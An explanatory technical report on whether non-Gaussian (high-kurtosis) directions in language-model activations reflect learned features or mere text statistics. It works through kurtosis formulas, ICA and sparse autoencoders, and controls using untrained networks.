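# Controls for telling learned features from input statistics in non-Gaussian neural network activations

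## What is non-Gaussianity in activations, and why is it read as a sign of learning?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its activations, the numbers it produces as it processes an input. A language model has far too many of these to read one by one, so researchers look for patterns that a person can name, such as one that appears when the text is about money. One way to find such patterns is to look at how the values are distributed. Most ways of combining the activations give values that roughly follow a bell curve, the Gaussian distribution. A few give values that are near zero almost everywhere and large in rare places, and researchers treat these as candidates for what the network has learned. But text itself is full of rare things, and a network with random weights still processes text, so the input alone could produce the same pattern.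 To tell the two causes apart, researchers need controls, which repeat the measurement with one possible cause removed.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token type is an entry in that vocabulary (GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 of them), and a token occurrence is one appearance of that entry in a text. For each occurrence, the model looks up a vector called the token's embedding. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a result from the current vector and adds it to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is the network's vector for one token occurrence at one layer.

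A direction is a vector of length one in the same space as the activations. We project an activation onto a direction by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The result is a number that measures how far the activation extends along that direction. A million token occurrences give a million numbers, and we then check whether their distribution looks Gaussian.

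### Excess kurtosis

The usual yardstick is excess kurtosis. For projections $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with mean $\bar z$ it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2\right)^2} - 3.$$

The numerator is the average fourth power of the deviations, and the denominator is the variance squared. Subtracting 3 puts a Gaussian at zero.

If a direction is either on or off, its excess kurtosis depends only on how often it is on. For example, if nine of ten token occurrences project to 0 on a direction and the tenth, the word "after", projects to 10, the mean is 1. Nine deviations are −1 and one is 9, so the variance is (9 + 81)/10 = 9 and the average fourth power is (9 + 6,561)/10 = 657. The excess kurtosis is 657/81 − 3, or about 5.1. If "after" is one in a hundred occurrences instead, the excess kurtosis is about 95, and if it is one in a thousand, about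 995. In the ten-occurrence example, replacing 10 with 1,000 still gives 5.1, because dividing by the squared variance cancels the scale.

Excess kurtosis is an imperfect test of Gaussianity because it can be zero for a non-Gaussian variable. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives the example of a variable that takes the values −a and a with probability p each and is otherwise zero. Its excess kurtosis is (1 − 6p)/(2p), which grows without limit as p shrinks but is zero at p = 1/6. Similarly, the on-off direction has zero excess kurtosis when it is on for about 21% of occurrences, and −2, the lowest possible value, when it is on for half of them. A search for high kurtosis will therefore miss a feature that is active on a large share of the text, however much training went into it.

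### Across tokens, not across coordinates

The kurtosis defined above describes how the projection of activations onto one direction varies across token occurrences. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), a well-known Anthropic study, instead measures kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's activation. It treats those coordinates as if they were independent samples, computes their kurtosis, and averages the result over many tokens. It does not subtract 3, so a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3 in its plots.

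Elhage and colleagues asked whether the network's coordinate axes are special. In theory they should not be, because every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through an arbitrary linear map, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the output unchanged. Yet in a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, the value for a Gaussian, and a random rotation of the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately.

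Rotation has no such effect on kurtosis across tokens, because rotating the activations and the direction together leaves every projection unchanged. The same study also gives a good reason not to substitute one measure for the other. When the researchers trained models with random rotations inserted between the residual stream and the layers, the models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one, but the kurtosis across residual-stream coordinates was almost exactly 3. Evidently, a network can learn just as much without raising this kurtosis above 3.

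### Why a selective direction should stand out

The argument for measuring kurtosis across tokens starts from the central limit theorem. A sum of many independent contributions tends towards a Gaussian, whatever their individual distributions. Suppose an activation is such a sum, with most contributions absent at any given token. Its projection onto a random direction mixes many contributions and so looks Gaussian, while its projection onto a direction aligned with a single contribution is near zero at most tokens and large when that contribution appears.

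Forré gives the exact version. If independent sources each have variance one, and a direction mixes them with weights $w_j$ whose squares add up to one, then the excess kurtosis of the mixture is

$$\kappa = \sum_j w_j^4 \, \kappa_j.$$

Mixing independent sources quickly reduces excess kurtosis, because each source's contribution is multiplied by the fourth power of its weight. If a hundred sources, each with an excess kurtosis of 95 like the one-in-a-hundred word above, are mixed in equal parts, each weight is 1/10 and its fourth power is 1/10,000. The mixture's excess kurtosis is then 100 × 95/10,000 = 0.95. A direction has the full 95 only if it isolates one source.

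Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They argue that interference from the other active features should be roughly Gaussian, so a genuine feature will stand out for its heavy tails.

Real activations fit the assumptions only loosely. Words and topics occur together, so the contributions are not independent. A network may also represent more features than it has dimensions, in which case no direction completely isolates a single feature. A larger gap is that the mathematics describes mixtures of sources without reference to training. The sources could be concepts that the network has learned to represent, but they could equally be the words of the text, which enter at the network's input whether or not it has learned anything.

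### Two methods that find such directions

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this argument to search for non-Gaussian directions. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces the method with the standard example of two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different blend of the voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the blends alone. ICA first centres the data and whitens it, which means changing coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance one. It then looks for the rotation that makes the individual coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. The method fails if the sources are Gaussian, because whitened Gaussian data has the same distribution after any rotation, so no rotation is better than another. Standard ICA returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions.

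A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a dictionary of directions, which usually has more directions than the activations have dimensions. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, an encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero, which gives one coefficient per direction. A decoder then sums the directions, weighted by their coefficients. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero on any given token, and a quantity that is usually zero and occasionally large has high kurtosis by the arithmetic above. SAEs and ICA should therefore partly agree on which directions matter, though only ICA optimizes for non-Gaussianity directly.

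### What researchers have measured

An early test found only a weak link between non-Gaussianity and interpretability. Cunningham and colleagues had one language model describe when a feature is active and another predict the feature's activity from that description. They scored the feature's interpretability by the correlation between predicted and actual activity, then compared the scores with the kurtosis of each feature's activity. Their appendix gives the correlation between score and kurtosis as 0.24 in the text but 0.15 in the table. (For skew, the lopsidedness of the distribution, the figures are 0.19 and 0.20.) Kurtosis therefore accounts for between 2% and 6% of the variation in interpretability scores. These scores also measure how easily a feature can be described, not whether the network learned it. ICA did better than the other alternatives to SAEs, including random directions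 and the network's own coordinates, which they attribute to ICA favoring non-Gaussian components.

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, June 2026) reports the fullest measurement of kurtosis itself, in three trained models: GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. At each layer, Liu and Han collected activations at one million token positions from the Pile-10k text collection and scaled them all to the same length. They then computed the excess kurtosis of the projections onto the decoder directions of publicly released SAEs, the directions found by ICA, and 32,768 random directions per layer, which served as a null baseline.

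In all three models, random directions stayed close to Gaussian, SAE directions had clearly higher kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest.

Liu and Han found ICA directions more non-Gaussian than SAE directions, but this deserves little weight because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The two sets also aren't directly comparable, since they used the ICA directions that detect a component but the SAE directions that reconstruct the activation. They also found SAE directions more non-Gaussian than random ones, which is more informative because SAE training doesn't directly reward kurtosis.

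To test whether people can interpret the ICA directions, Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each of three models and had expert annotators label them. Of the 150 components, 142 received a usable label, and 127 received one with high confidence. A second expert then tested each high-confidence label by writing prompts that should activate the component and matching prompts that should not. This expert judged 121 labels supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong.

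One of the clearest components, in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298. In the sentence "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", its score at "after" has a magnitude of 22.4, which drops to 1.0 when "after" is replaced with "when". Six of the eight components that the annotators could not interpret had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, which suggests that the statistic tracks something people can recognize. But a high value does not guarantee that people can interpret a component, since another of the eight had an excess kurtosis of 75.

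Liu and Han conclude that the components are more than artifacts of high kurtosis. The audit supports this well if it means that the components respond to identifiable things in the text, but it is much weaker evidence that the network learned them. The annotators classed 54 of the 150 components as responding mainly to the identity of a word, which is already part of the input. A direction that picks out "after" would get the same label whether training had created it or the network had merely passed the word along. The annotators also labelled no components from an untrained network, so there is no baseline for the 142 out of 150 that they successfully labelled.

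The random directions do not fill this gap, because they show what a typical direction looks like in a particular cloud of activations, and a typical direction can look Gaussian for reasons unrelated to training. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (Meckes, 2008) builds on a theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman that if high-dimensional data vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another, most one-dimensional projections are close to Gaussian regardless of the data's structure. Liu and Han's length normalization makes the lengths equal. Meckes also shows that, under such conditions, the expected number of random tries needed to find a clearly non-Gaussian direction grows exponentially with the dimension. Even 32,768 tries may therefore provide very little information about the exceptional directions in a cloud.

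ICA searched for its directions, whereas the random directions were not optimized, and a search will find directions that look non-Gaussian even in pure noise. In whitened Gaussian noise with d dimensions and n samples, a direction pointing at one of the samples has an excess kurtosis of roughly d²/n, which is 4 for 2,000 dimensions and a million samples. This search effect probably explains little of the result, since most of the audited components have an excess kurtosis well above 4 and the function that Liu and Han maximize is less sensitive than kurtosis to a single extreme value. Still, a fair comparison would run the same search on the null data as on the real data.

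*ICA Lens* includes no such null, since Liu and Han did not fit ICA to an untrained network or to shuffled text. Their closest control is an analysis of the embedding layer, which removes the effect of context but not of learning, because the embeddings are also trained. Every activation in the kurtosis comparison comes from a trained network processing ordinary text, so each measurement reflects both learned features and input statistics. The comparison therefore can't show what the same measurement would be if the network had learned nothing.

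## How can non-Gaussian activations arise without learning?

Even without training, the projection of activations onto a direction can have high excess kurtosis for two reasons. A few token occurrences may lie far from the others along that direction, or the activation vectors may differ in length, so that the projection spreads more widely at some tokens than at others. For each case, a short formula gives the kurtosis to expect from text alone.

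### A rare token that shifts the projection

Suppose one token type makes up a fraction $p$ of all token occurrences, and let $q = 1-p$. The projection is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every token, plus a fixed offset $a$ at tokens of this type.

The easiest way to get the kurtosis is through the fourth cumulant, which is the fourth central moment minus three times the squared variance. Dividing it by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis. Fourth cumulants of independent variables add up, just as variances do, and a Gaussian's is zero. The noise therefore adds nothing to the numerator and 1 to the variance. The on-off part has variance $a^2pq$ and fourth cumulant $a^4pq(1-6pq)$, so

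$$\kappa = \frac{a^4\,pq\,(1-6pq)}{(1+a^2pq)^2}.$$

| Offset $a$ | $p$ = 5% | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 23.5 | 8.2 |
| 27.7 | 14.3 | 74.2 | 188 |
| No noise | 15 | 95 | 995 |

With an offset of 10, the kurtosis rises as the token gets rarer and then falls again. When $a^2p$ is well above 1, the token's occurrences supply most of the variance, so the projection behaves like a pure on-off direction, whose kurtosis grows with rarity. When $a^2p$ is well below 1, the noise supplies most of the variance and the kurtosis is roughly $a^4p$, which shrinks with rarity because fewer occurrences are left in the tail. The kurtosis peaks near the crossover at $p = 1/a^2$, where it is about $a^2/4$. For an offset of 10, the peak is about 24, near a frequency of 1%.

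If the token is "after", with a frequency of 0.1% and an offset of 10, then of a million token occurrences, a thousand project to around 10 and the rest scatter around 0. The excess kurtosis along this "after" direction is 8.2.

The component for "after" that Liu and Han found in GPT-2 Small is more extreme, with an excess kurtosis of 298, but the same formula can account for it. Whitening gives the component's scores an overall variance of one, and "after" scored −22.4 in one test sentence and −22.7 in another ("The puppy ran after the ball"). If every "after" scores about that much and everything else is Gaussian noise, the kurtosis implies that "after" makes up about 0.12% of the tokens, with an offset of about 35 noise standard deviations. That is a plausible frequency for an English word, and counting "after" in the text would test this explanation. The calculation requires only one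 fact about the model, that it gives "after" its own vector.

### A random table of vectors is enough

An untrained model also gives each token type its own vector, because it looks up the same row of its embedding table each time the token appears. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) model such a table in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* by drawing each entry independently from a standard Gaussian.

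With 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2 Small, each vector has a length close to √768, or about 27.7. The vector for "after" therefore has a projection of about 27.7 onto its own direction. The vectors of all other token types are independent of this direction, so their projections are standard Gaussian values. At a frequency of 0.1%, this offset gives an excess kurtosis near 188 before any layer has acted and without any learning. That is over twenty times the 8.2 of the "after" direction.

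The figure is approximate because each common word contributes the same value every time it appears. The background is therefore less smoothly distributed than Gaussian noise, and the kurtosis will vary from one random table to another.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy also use a direction along the most common token's own vector, to show that a few directions hold much of the total size of the activations. They don't study kurtosis, but their token counts can be used to estimate how many high-kurtosis directions a random table should contain. In their language-model training run, with a vocabulary of 50,257, the most common token made up about 1/26 of the text. They note that this fits a Zipf law, in which a token's frequency falls as a power of its rank, with an exponent of about 0.86. Under that law, the token with a frequency of 0.1% ranks about 70th. Combined with the kurtosis formula, the law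 implies that roughly the 10,000 most common token types would each have a direction with an excess kurtosis of 8 or more. The most common token would reach only about 20, because it is so frequent.

This depends on each token having the same vector every time it occurs. If every occurrence had a new random vector, a direction along one of those vectors would single out one occurrence in a million, and the excess kurtosis along it would be about 0.6.

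Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this variation as a control for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. When they replaced a trained model's embeddings with fresh Gaussian noise at every occurrence of a token, the automated interpretability scores of the SAE features fell close to chance. Many networks with random weights but consistent embeddings scored about as well as trained ones. The scores measure how well a written description identifies the tokens where a feature is active, so they are only indirect evidence about kurtosis. But they suggest that giving each token a consistent vector is enough to produce describable features. Heap and colleagues propose that text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or that random layers may amplify or even create such structure. Their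 toy models make both explanations plausible but don't establish which is correct.

Later layers can dilute a token's offset. If the network adds an independent random vector of the same typical length, the noise standard deviation rises from 1 to √2 and the offset falls from 27.7 to 19.6 noise standard deviations. For a token with 0.1% frequency, the excess kurtosis then drops from 188 to about 76, which is still far from Gaussian.

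### Activations of different lengths

For the second mechanism, suppose no token has an offset, but the spread of the projection varies. Write the projection as $z = sg$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian and $s$ is a positive number that varies from one token occurrence to the next, independently of $g$. This is a scale mixture. Since the average fourth power of a standard Gaussian is 3, the average of $z^4$ is $3\,E[s^4]$, while the average of $z^2$ is $E[s^2]$. The excess kurtosis is therefore

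$$\kappa = \frac{3\,E[s^4]}{(E[s^2])^2} - 3 = \frac{3\,\mathrm{Var}(s^2)}{(E[s^2])^2}.$$

If 1% of the activation vectors are five times as long as the rest, the average of $s^2$ is 1.24 and the average of $s^4$ is 7.24. The excess kurtosis is then 3 × 7.24/1.24² − 3, or about 11, which is higher than the 8.2 of the "after" direction. It appears in every typical direction, so random directions are a reasonable check for differences in length. They are a very poor check for rare offsets, which show up only in directions that point towards the token's vector.

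A random embedding table contributes almost nothing through this second route. The squared lengths of its vectors, divided by 768, have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2/768, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 0.008. Large differences in length must come from elsewhere in the network.

### What most directions look like

Scale mixtures matter here because, under fairly weak conditions, they are what most projections of high-dimensional data look like. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011) give the exact conditions in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the data, in $D$ dimensions. As $D$ grows, most one-dimensional projections settle on one common distribution if and only if

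- the squared length $\|X\|^2/D$ settles on a limiting distribution, and
- the product $X\cdot X'/D$ tends to zero, so that independent draws are nearly at right angles.

The common distribution is then a mixture of Gaussians centred at zero, whose variances follow the limiting distribution of $\|X\|^2/D$. If $\|X\|^2/D$ converges to a constant, the mixture is a single Gaussian. Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1984 that the two conditions are sufficient, and Dümbgen and Zerial later showed that they are also necessary.

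One of their examples resembles a network with sparse features. Each coordinate is either off or on, and the number on at once follows a Poisson distribution with mean and variance λ, so the vectors vary in length. The formula then gives an excess kurtosis of 3/λ along typical directions, or 0.3 when λ is 10. Data made entirely of rare on-off features can therefore look almost Gaussian along most directions.

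Real activations have a fixed number of dimensions, so a result about the limit does not fully cover them. Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012) prove a version for finite $D$ in *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*. For centred data and most directions, the share of the data in any interval differs from the scale mixture's prediction by at most about $(E/D)^{1/4}$, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The eccentricity $E$ is the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the squared length per dimension that nearly all the vectors exceed. This bound is loose, since $(E/D)^{1/4}$ is 0.19 for 768 dimensions even when $E = 1$, and $E$ is usually larger because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The bound also does not tightly constrain kurtosis, because a handful of extreme values can change kurtosis greatly while barely changing the share of data in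 any interval.

The theorem also allows exceptional directions, and one of Dasgupta and colleagues' examples, the simplex, has very strong ones. A simplex in $D$ dimensions is a set of $D+1$ points, all equally far from the centre and from one another, much like a vocabulary of equally common words, each with its own vector. Dasgupta and colleagues plot a typical two-dimensional projection of a simplex in 1,000 dimensions next to a true Gaussian sample, and the two are hard to tell apart. But along the direction from the centre through any one of the 1,001 points, the other 1,000 all project to the same value. This is a pure on-off direction with a frequency of 1/1,001, and the formula for rare offsets gives it an excess kurtosis of about 996. The contrast that Liu and Han found between random and selected directions therefore also appears in a simplex, with no network involved.

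Dasgupta and colleagues also tested word counts from Reuters news articles about Canada. Typical projections looked like scale mixtures of Gaussians, while projections onto the directions of greatest variance suggested that non-Gaussian projections exist too. This is again a property of text before any network has processed it. The theorem's guarantee becomes useless when the data forms well-separated clusters, because a typical projection keeps the clusters apart.

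### An earlier case in vision science

Vision researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) reviews the background. In 1987, David Field studied filters that respond to contrast at a particular orientation and scale. Their responses to photographs were close to zero most of the time and occasionally very large. Field called this sparseness and argued that it was valuable for a neural code. The filters with the sparsest responses had settings close to those of cells in the visual cortex, so high kurtosis looked like a sign that a filter had found meaningful structure.

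The objection, made in 1996, was that local contrast varies across a photograph. A filter that ignores overall brightness responds weakly in a patch of clear sky and strongly in a patch of foliage, whatever shapes are there. Its responses form a scale mixture, and the variation in contrast alone predicts their kurtosis well. Maximizing kurtosis also led to an uninteresting filter. Of those tested, the filter with the highest kurtosis subtracted one pixel from its neighbour and had the worst signal-to-noise ratio.

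Later work supported the scale-mixture account. Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, showed that these mixtures accurately describe both the heavy tails of single filter responses and the way the responses vary together. Lyu and Simoncelli (2009), in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, showed that a scale mixture of this kind has the same distribution in every direction once whitened, so ICA gains nothing over whitening, just as with Gaussian data. They found that the responses of neighbouring filters fit this model better than they fit ICA's model of blended independent sources. Rescaling the lengths of the response vectors also removed much more of the dependence between filters than ICA did.

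The same arithmetic applies to text. If raw activations have high kurtosis in nearly every direction, differences in the lengths of the activation vectors are the first cause to suspect, and the high kurtosis is not evidence that any particular direction is a feature.

The cause of the variation doesn't carry over as well from images to text. Contrast is a matter of degree, and raising it in a patch of an image strengthens the responses of all the filters there at once. A word instead has an identity, which the network maps to a vector, so rare offsets are the more natural concern for text. Liu and Han's results also point this way, since their ICA directions stood out even though all activations had the same length. Differences in length are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for their components, but rare offsets remain a possible one.

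### Where the two mechanisms occur in text

Token identity, frequency, position, length and topic are five properties of text and of the vectors that represent it that can produce these effects. Token identity supplies the offset, and frequency sets how often it occurs. Frequency alone can change the kurtosis a great deal. With an offset of 10, a word that makes up 1% of the text produces nearly three times the kurtosis of one that makes up 0.1%.

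Position can produce non-Gaussian activations through either mechanism. Many networks add a vector for each position to the token's embedding, which gives the first token of every document a fixed offset. Liu and Han cut their documents off at 1,024 tokens. In a document of that length, the first token makes up about 0.1% of all tokens, so an offset of 10 produces an excess kurtosis of about 8, almost the same as in the "after" direction.

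A token's position can also change its vector's length. Language models of this type use attention, which mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. In an untrained network with small weights, attention roughly averages over the current token and all earlier ones. Averaging $t$ independent vectors divides the typical squared length by $t$, so attention's output is longest at the first token and shrinks from there. If we treat the tokens as independent draws, the scale-mixture formula gives an excess kurtosis of about 87 for typical directions in that output over 1,024 positions.

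The effect nearly disappears once the network adds this output to the residual stream. The stream already holds a full-length token vector at every position, and if the attention output at the first token is no longer than that vector, the excess kurtosis of the sum is below 0.01. The measured kurtosis therefore depends heavily on where in the network a researcher collects the activations.

Activation vectors can differ much more in length in trained models. Liu and Han mention rare massive activations and attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention from other tokens. They found that ICA was slow or unstable on the raw activations and worked better once every vector had the same length.

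A topic acts as a rare offset shared across a whole document. For a given offset, excess kurtosis depends only on the share of token occurrences that have it, so a topic that covers 1% of the text with an offset of 10 has the same excess kurtosis, 23.5, as a single word with that frequency and offset. An untrained network can pick up topics through the averaging in attention. A medical article repeats medical words, which shifts the average towards their vectors at every later token. This shift is likely to be small, though, and with an offset of 3 the same topic would have an excess kurtosis of only 0.6.

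Topics also make the amount of independent data smaller than the token count suggests. A million tokens is 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, so a topic that covers 0.1% of the text may come from a single document.

Liu and Han's components fit this ordering. One that responds to scientific citations has an excess kurtosis of 33 and one that responds to gaming language has 31, against 298 for the one that responds to "after". For each component, Liu and Han also found the shortest stretch of text ending at a token that still triggers the component there. In all three models, this stretch tended to be shorter for components with higher kurtosis, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. The most non-Gaussian components are thus mostly local, responding to a single token or a short phrase. Single-token components are also the easiest to reproduce with a random table of vectors.

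## What does an untrained network show?

A random table of word vectors can produce directions with high excess kurtosis, and adding random layers could weaken those directions or create new ones. The most direct check is to run the same text through the same architecture with random weights and repeat the analysis. Any non-Gaussianity in those activations comes from the text and the architecture, because none of the weights were learned.

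For a fair comparison, the researcher has to run ICA or an SAE separately on each network, with the same text and preprocessing, and compare the directions it finds. The word "After" has an unrelated vector in each network, so the direction that isolates it in the trained network is arbitrary in the random one, and projections onto it there will probably look Gaussian. Reusing the trained network's directions would therefore make almost any of them look learned.

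### Ways to build the control

Researchers have used four kinds of untrained network, which keep different amounts of the trained one.

| Untrained network | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Original initialization | The architecture and the run's own starting weights | The weights may have a very different scale |
| Matched Gaussian weights | The mean and variance of each weight matrix | Extreme weights disappear |
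| Shuffled weights | Every value in each weight matrix | Large weights end up in arbitrary places |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The embeddings | Some learning remains |

The original initialization is easy to get for Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released with checkpoints from throughout training, including step 0. But training changes the size of the weights, and their size determines how much each layer adds to the residual stream. A step-0 network may therefore mix context into its activations at a very different rate from the trained network, and that difference alone would change the kurtosis.

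Replacing trained weights with Gaussian ones of the same mean and variance preserves their scale but not the shape of their distribution. *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, plots Pythia's weights over training and finds that most types of weight matrix start out Gaussian and develop heavy tails. Shuffling the entries within each trained matrix keeps those tails but scatters large weights that training may have concentrated in a few rows.

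Randomizing the later layers while keeping the trained embeddings tests only what those layers have added. Conjecture's plots show that the embeddings of digits and letters develop clear patterns of similarity early in training. A high-kurtosis direction in a network with random layers might therefore pick out the digits as a group, and this would still be a learned feature because it comes from the trained embeddings.

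### A one-layer test from 2023

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the control in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study. They had trained SAEs on the 512 values inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of a one-layer language model. The MLP is the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately. An interesting SAE feature might reflect correlations in the text rather than anything about the model, so they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations.

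Many features from the shuffled model responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. This conclusion is based on their own interpretation of the features, and it concerns SAE features, not excess kurtosis.

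Single-token features appeared even without training, so the "after" direction may not be learned. But Bricken and colleagues also found that a single-token feature in a trained model can combine several learned features. With a small dictionary, the SAE had features that seemed to fire on every instance of one token. With a larger dictionary, these split into many features for the same token in different contexts. One dictionary had over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the". If we dismiss a direction that appears to detect a word because a random network has a similar one, we may therefore miss several learned features.

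### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in January 2025 and was part of the ICLR conference in 2026, extended the test to deeper networks. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions:

- the trained model;
- the model at step 0;
- a model with matched Gaussian weights throughout, including the embeddings;
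- a model with matched Gaussian weights in its layers, but with the trained embeddings and output matrix;
- the trained model with fresh Gaussian noise in place of the embedding at every token occurrence.

They trained SAEs on the residual stream, at every layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a public text collection. It had 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, and it kept only the 32 largest coefficients at each token.

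This design fixes the sparsity in advance. Activations in the 70-million-parameter model have 512 dimensions, so the SAE has 32,768 features, and the average feature is active on one token occurrence in 1,024. A binary feature that rare has an excess kurtosis of about 1,000. The SAE's coefficients will therefore be highly non-Gaussian on almost any activations, so their kurtosis cannot distinguish trained networks from random ones. The kurtosis of the activations' projections onto the SAE's directions might distinguish them, but Heap and colleagues did not measure it.

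They measured interpretability instead. For 100 randomly chosen features per SAE, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description based on the text where the feature was most active. Given passages with certain tokens marked, it then used only the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

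In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with fresh noise stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, so the gap that Bricken and colleagues saw in a one-layer model narrowed with size. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size and when they trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens.

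The network at step 0 differed more from the trained model than the versions with matched weights did, most visibly in the size of the SAE coefficients in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that the scale of the weights explains this. If they are right, a comparison against step 0 alone would partly measure how much the weights grew during training.

Another of their results limits what can be concluded from the similar scores. For the 1-billion-parameter model, they also trained much smaller SAEs, with twice as many features as dimensions and only four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse, yet their interpretability scores barely changed. The scores could therefore also be similar for two networks that differ greatly.

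### Which tokens does a feature respond to?

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the networks. For each feature, they took the text where it is most active and added up its activity on each token type. Dividing by the total gives each type's share $p_i$, and the spread of these shares is their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A feature that is active only on "after" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight token types has an entropy of 3.

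In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth. When all the weights of the largest model were randomized, one feature from layer 20 responded to "Stark" in the name of the town Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark, the comic-book hero. The twenty random layers had added nothing that distinguished the three. In the trained model, a feature from layer 8 responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

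Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high scores. These features responded to many different tokens for a reason that a description can capture. In the random networks, scores fell as entropy rose. High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, because the version with fresh noise had high entropy throughout, yet its features were active on unrelated tokens and no description fitted them. The average score doesn't show this difference between the trained and random networks, because a feature for one word and a feature for an abstract topic can score equally well.

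Kurtosis has the same limitation. Two directions can have equal excess kurtosis even if the extreme values come from one word in the first and from many words in the second. A researcher could check for this difference by applying the entropy formula to the extreme projections along each ICA direction.

### What random layers do to sparse inputs

Heap and colleagues' argument that random layers preserve sparse structure starts from an activation $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of mostly inactive sources, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

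$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon,$$

which has the same sparse sources in new directions.

For excess kurtosis, we can make this argument exact. The projection of the output onto a direction $v$ is

$$v\cdot(Wx) = (W^{\top}v)\cdot x,$$

which is also a projection of the input, onto $W^{\top}v$. The length of $W^{\top}v$ doesn't matter because kurtosis ignores scale. If $W$ is invertible, every input direction therefore has a counterpart in the output with exactly the same excess kurtosis. A random linear layer moves the most non-Gaussian direction but cannot make it any more Gaussian.

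The network's own coordinates can look nearly Gaussian even when ICA finds non-Gaussian directions. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) derives that multiplying by a random Gaussian matrix shrinks the excess kurtosis of output values, pooled across coordinates, to a term on the order of 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Each output coordinate mixes many inputs, and this random mixing makes typical directions look Gaussian but leaves exceptional ones for ICA to find. Near-Gaussian coordinates in an untrained network are therefore not evidence that a search for non-Gaussian directions would find none.

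Attention can dilute a word's offset because it mixes in vectors from other tokens. If everything the layers add to a random embedding is independent noise, the noise's total squared length must be nearly seven times the embedding's to reduce the excess kurtosis for "after" from 188 to 8.2. An MLP that acts directly on the embeddings gives the same output each time "after" appears, so it adds a second consistent offset rather than diluting the first.

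The MLP can also create non-Gaussianity. Many MLPs set negative values to zero, and doing this to a standard Gaussian gives an excess kurtosis of about 2.4. The values inside an MLP, which Bricken and colleagues studied, would therefore be non-Gaussian even with random weights and Gaussian input.

Heap and colleagues simulated 512 sparse features in a space of 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed the data through a two-layer MLP with random weights. For comparison, they used Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation. Before the MLP, an SAE could represent the sparse data with much sparser coefficients than the Gaussian data at the same accuracy. This advantage had almost disappeared after the MLP. They take this as a sign that a random MLP produces fairly sparse output whatever its input.

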